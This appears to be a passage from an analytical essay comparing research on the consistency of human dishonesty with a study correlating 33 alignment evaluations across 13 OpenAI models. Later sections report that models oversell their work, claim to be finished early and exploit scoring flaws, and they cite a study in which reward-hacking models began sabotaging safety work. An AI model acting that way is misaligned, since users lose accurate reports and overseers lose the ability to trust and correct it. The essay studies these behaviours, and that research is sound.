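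Studies that observe cheating have a different problem because researchers usually can't tell who lied. In a typical task, people toss a coin in private and win money if they report heads. The privacy makes lying safe, but researchers can still compare the number of reported wins with the number expected by chance. Suppose 100 people each toss twice, and 40 of them always claim to have won while the other 60 always tell the truth. On average, 70 people claim a win on each toss, and 55 claim a win on both. The correlation between the two reports is only 0.29, even though every person is consistent.

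In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical model to estimate how consistently people behave dishonestly. They measured dishonesty in 1,916 people on three occasions up to three years apart. The tasks were a mind game, a coin toss and a lottery (University of Marburg, *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations*, 2024). The prize was money in some tasks and getting out of tedious work in others. Thielmann and colleagues found strong consistency in most cases, and people who scored high for honesty and humility on a personality questionnaire cheated less.

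Correlations are weaker when the two measures have less in common:

- In *Profiling nursing students’ dishonest behaviour*, overall dishonesty in the classroom and in clinical work correlated at 0.39 among 446 students. Most correlations between one kind of classroom dishonesty and one kind of clinical dishonesty were below 0.3, as the argument about totals would predict.
- In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, people who followed a rule that cost them money reported lower die rolls about a week later, when high rolls paid more. The correlation was −0.29.
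- *What Deters Crime?* compared suspiciously lucky die rolls with people's own estimates of how likely they were to break the law. The correlation was 0.08 across five countries. It was 0.26 in the United States and 0.20 in Germany, mainly because of the students in those samples.

The die-roll figures are probably too low, for the same reason as in the coin example. Even so, they don't seem to show the strong consistency that Thielmann and colleagues report.

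In *Character and Consistency*, the philosopher John Doris distinguishes stable traits from consistent ones, which removes most of the apparent conflict. A trait is stable if it shows up repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent if it also shows up across very different ones, including some that make the behaviour difficult. A child who copies from an answer key every time, but never steals, has a stable habit but not a consistent trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, Doris and his fellow sceptic Gilbert Harman accepted such "local" traits and doubted only that most people have traits that hold across situations.

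Thielmann and colleagues tested something close to stability, using tasks that looked different but all let people profit from a false report that nobody could trace to them. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann explains that earlier research compared very different situations, and she warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another. The best modern evidence therefore supports transfer of human honesty between situations with the same structure, but it doesn't overturn the weak correlations reported in 1928.

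### Thirty-three tests of thirteen models

Jagadeesh and colleagues applied the same method to models before running their training experiments. They collected the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, covering topics including deception, factuality, sycophancy, reward hacking and health advice. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated a rank correlation, which measures how similar the models' rankings are on the two.

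They also computed the first principal component of the 33 scores, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. They then left out one evaluation at a time and used the first component of the others to predict the models' order on it. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times.

Capable models might do better on many of these evaluations simply because they know more. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after subtracting the part of each evaluation score that they could predict from the models' scores in science, mathematics and programming.

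| | Original scores | Capability removed | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between two evaluations | 0.107 | 0.063 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 28.2% | 28.8% | 15.3–20.8% |
| Correlation with an evaluation left out | 0.288 | 0.165 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

The evaluations have only a little in common. The last row mostly restates the first, even though it involves prediction, because the formula for predicting one new test gives 0.29 for 32 tests with an average correlation of 0.107.

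The first component's share of variance is also less impressive than it sounds. Scores from 13 models can have at most 12 components, so an average component explains over 8 per cent of the variance, and the largest will explain more by chance. A component can also give some evaluations negative weights, so that models that do better on those do worse on others. A large first component therefore doesn't show on its own that models that behave well on one evaluation also behave well on the rest.

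The correlations vary a lot from pair to pair. Two tests of sycophancy agreed closely, as did two tests of whether a model declines questions it lacks the information to answer. Two tests of reward hacking did not, although they nominally measure the same thing. Jagadeesh and colleagues' own test of beneficial traits correlated much more strongly than average, at 0.85 with an internal factuality test and 0.84 with a test of deception. These are the highest of about thirty correlations, so luck probably inflates them, but with 13 models, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.6 for any given pair.

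### Why the models are hard to compare with children

The 0.107 for models and Hartshorne and May's 0.20 for children measure different things, so they don't show that models are half as consistent as children. All the children's tests concerned deceit, whereas the OpenAI set also includes moral reasoning, harmful requests and medical advice. The OpenAI set mainly tests a separate claim, which Doris calls evaluative integration, that people with one good trait tend to have others. A fair comparison would use only the honesty evaluations.

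Aggregation is also a weaker reply for models. A child's score on one test comes from a single afternoon, but a model's score is usually an average over many prompts, so much of the noise has already cancelled out. If two such averages barely correlate, a more likely explanation than noise is that the evaluations measure different things, or that the models differ too little for their order to mean much. An evaluation that nearly every model passes, for example, can't show which of them are honest. *Character and Consistency* makes a related point about people, that behaviour is good evidence of a trait only in situations where people vary.

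The 13 models are not independent either. GPT-5.2 appears in Instant, Thinking and Codex versions, which presumably share much of their training. Shuffling the scores treats the models as unrelated, so the range expected by chance is probably wider than the one in the table.

Time is the most serious confound. Scores on the beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. If a company works on both sycophancy and invented citations over the same two years, newer models will do better on both, and the two scores will correlate even if neither effort affected the other. Controlling for capability doesn't remove this confound, because a company can improve its safety training without changing how well a model does mathematics. Adjusting for release date would help, but it would leave even less variation among 13 models. Jagadeesh and colleagues limit their conclusion to this set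 of models. Adding models from other developers, with different priorities and schedules, would test that conclusion better than adding another thirty evaluations.

### Overselling without covering up

In people, dishonest acts often occur together because one creates a motive for the next. An employee who falsely says a job is finished has something to hide, and may forge a record or blame a colleague if the manager asks about it. Some alignment researchers argued in 2026 that language models don't usually behave like this. Models oversell their work, say they have finished before they have, and exploit flaws in how a task is scored. When a user points this out, they tend to admit it and apologise, then do it again.

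If that is right, it weakens the analogy with human character. Catching an employee in one such lie is a good reason to check his expenses, because we assume that someone willing to deceive in one case may do so in the other. A model's overselling may instead come from a habit of producing text that sounds like a successful report, without any wish to deceive. In that case, it would be poor evidence about whether the model would hide its mistakes from an auditor.

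The same researchers tested how far a narrow habit of this kind spreads. They trained a Qwen model on its own wrong but plausible arguments about whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, and trained a copy on arguments that reached the right answer. On unrelated tests of dishonesty, the two models usually changed by about the same amount, so the falsehoods seem to have had little effect beyond the original task. But a wrong guess about a blogger is a mild falsehood, and the result may not hold for training that rewards deliberate deceit.

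As evidence on the other side, Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to exploit flaws in their reward during reinforcement learning and, at about the same point in training, began trying to sabotage safety work. Cheating and sabotage can evidently go together in models, at least after some kinds of training.

Models may also have had fewer reasons to cover anything up. A person has a reputation to protect and remembers what he said last week. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which repeated transgressions could tip people into cheating continuously, so some of the consistency in human dishonesty may come from past lying rather than from a pre-existing trait. A model without memory between conversations begins each test with no such history. Long tasks, in which a model can withhold information and lose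 something if its earlier falsehood is discovered, would better test whether it covers up as people do.

### Correlation and the effect of training

Even a strong correlation would not establish that changing one behaviour changes another, since the developer may have worked on each separately.

A weak correlation doesn't rule out transfer either. Suppose a general tendency towards honesty affects scores on every evaluation, but all 13 models have it to nearly the same degree because they had similar training. The differences between their scores would then come from factors specific to each evaluation, and the correlations would be close to zero. Training that strengthened the general tendency would still raise every score.

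Jagadeesh and colleagues' results include a case that fits each warning. Their evaluations correlated only weakly with one another, yet rewarding beneficial traits improved most of the evaluations they tried. Across the 13 models, the trait scores correlated at 0.76 with a test of compliance with OpenAI's model spec. But when training raised the trait scores by about 0.2, compliance on questions that neither model refused rose only from 0.79 to 0.81.
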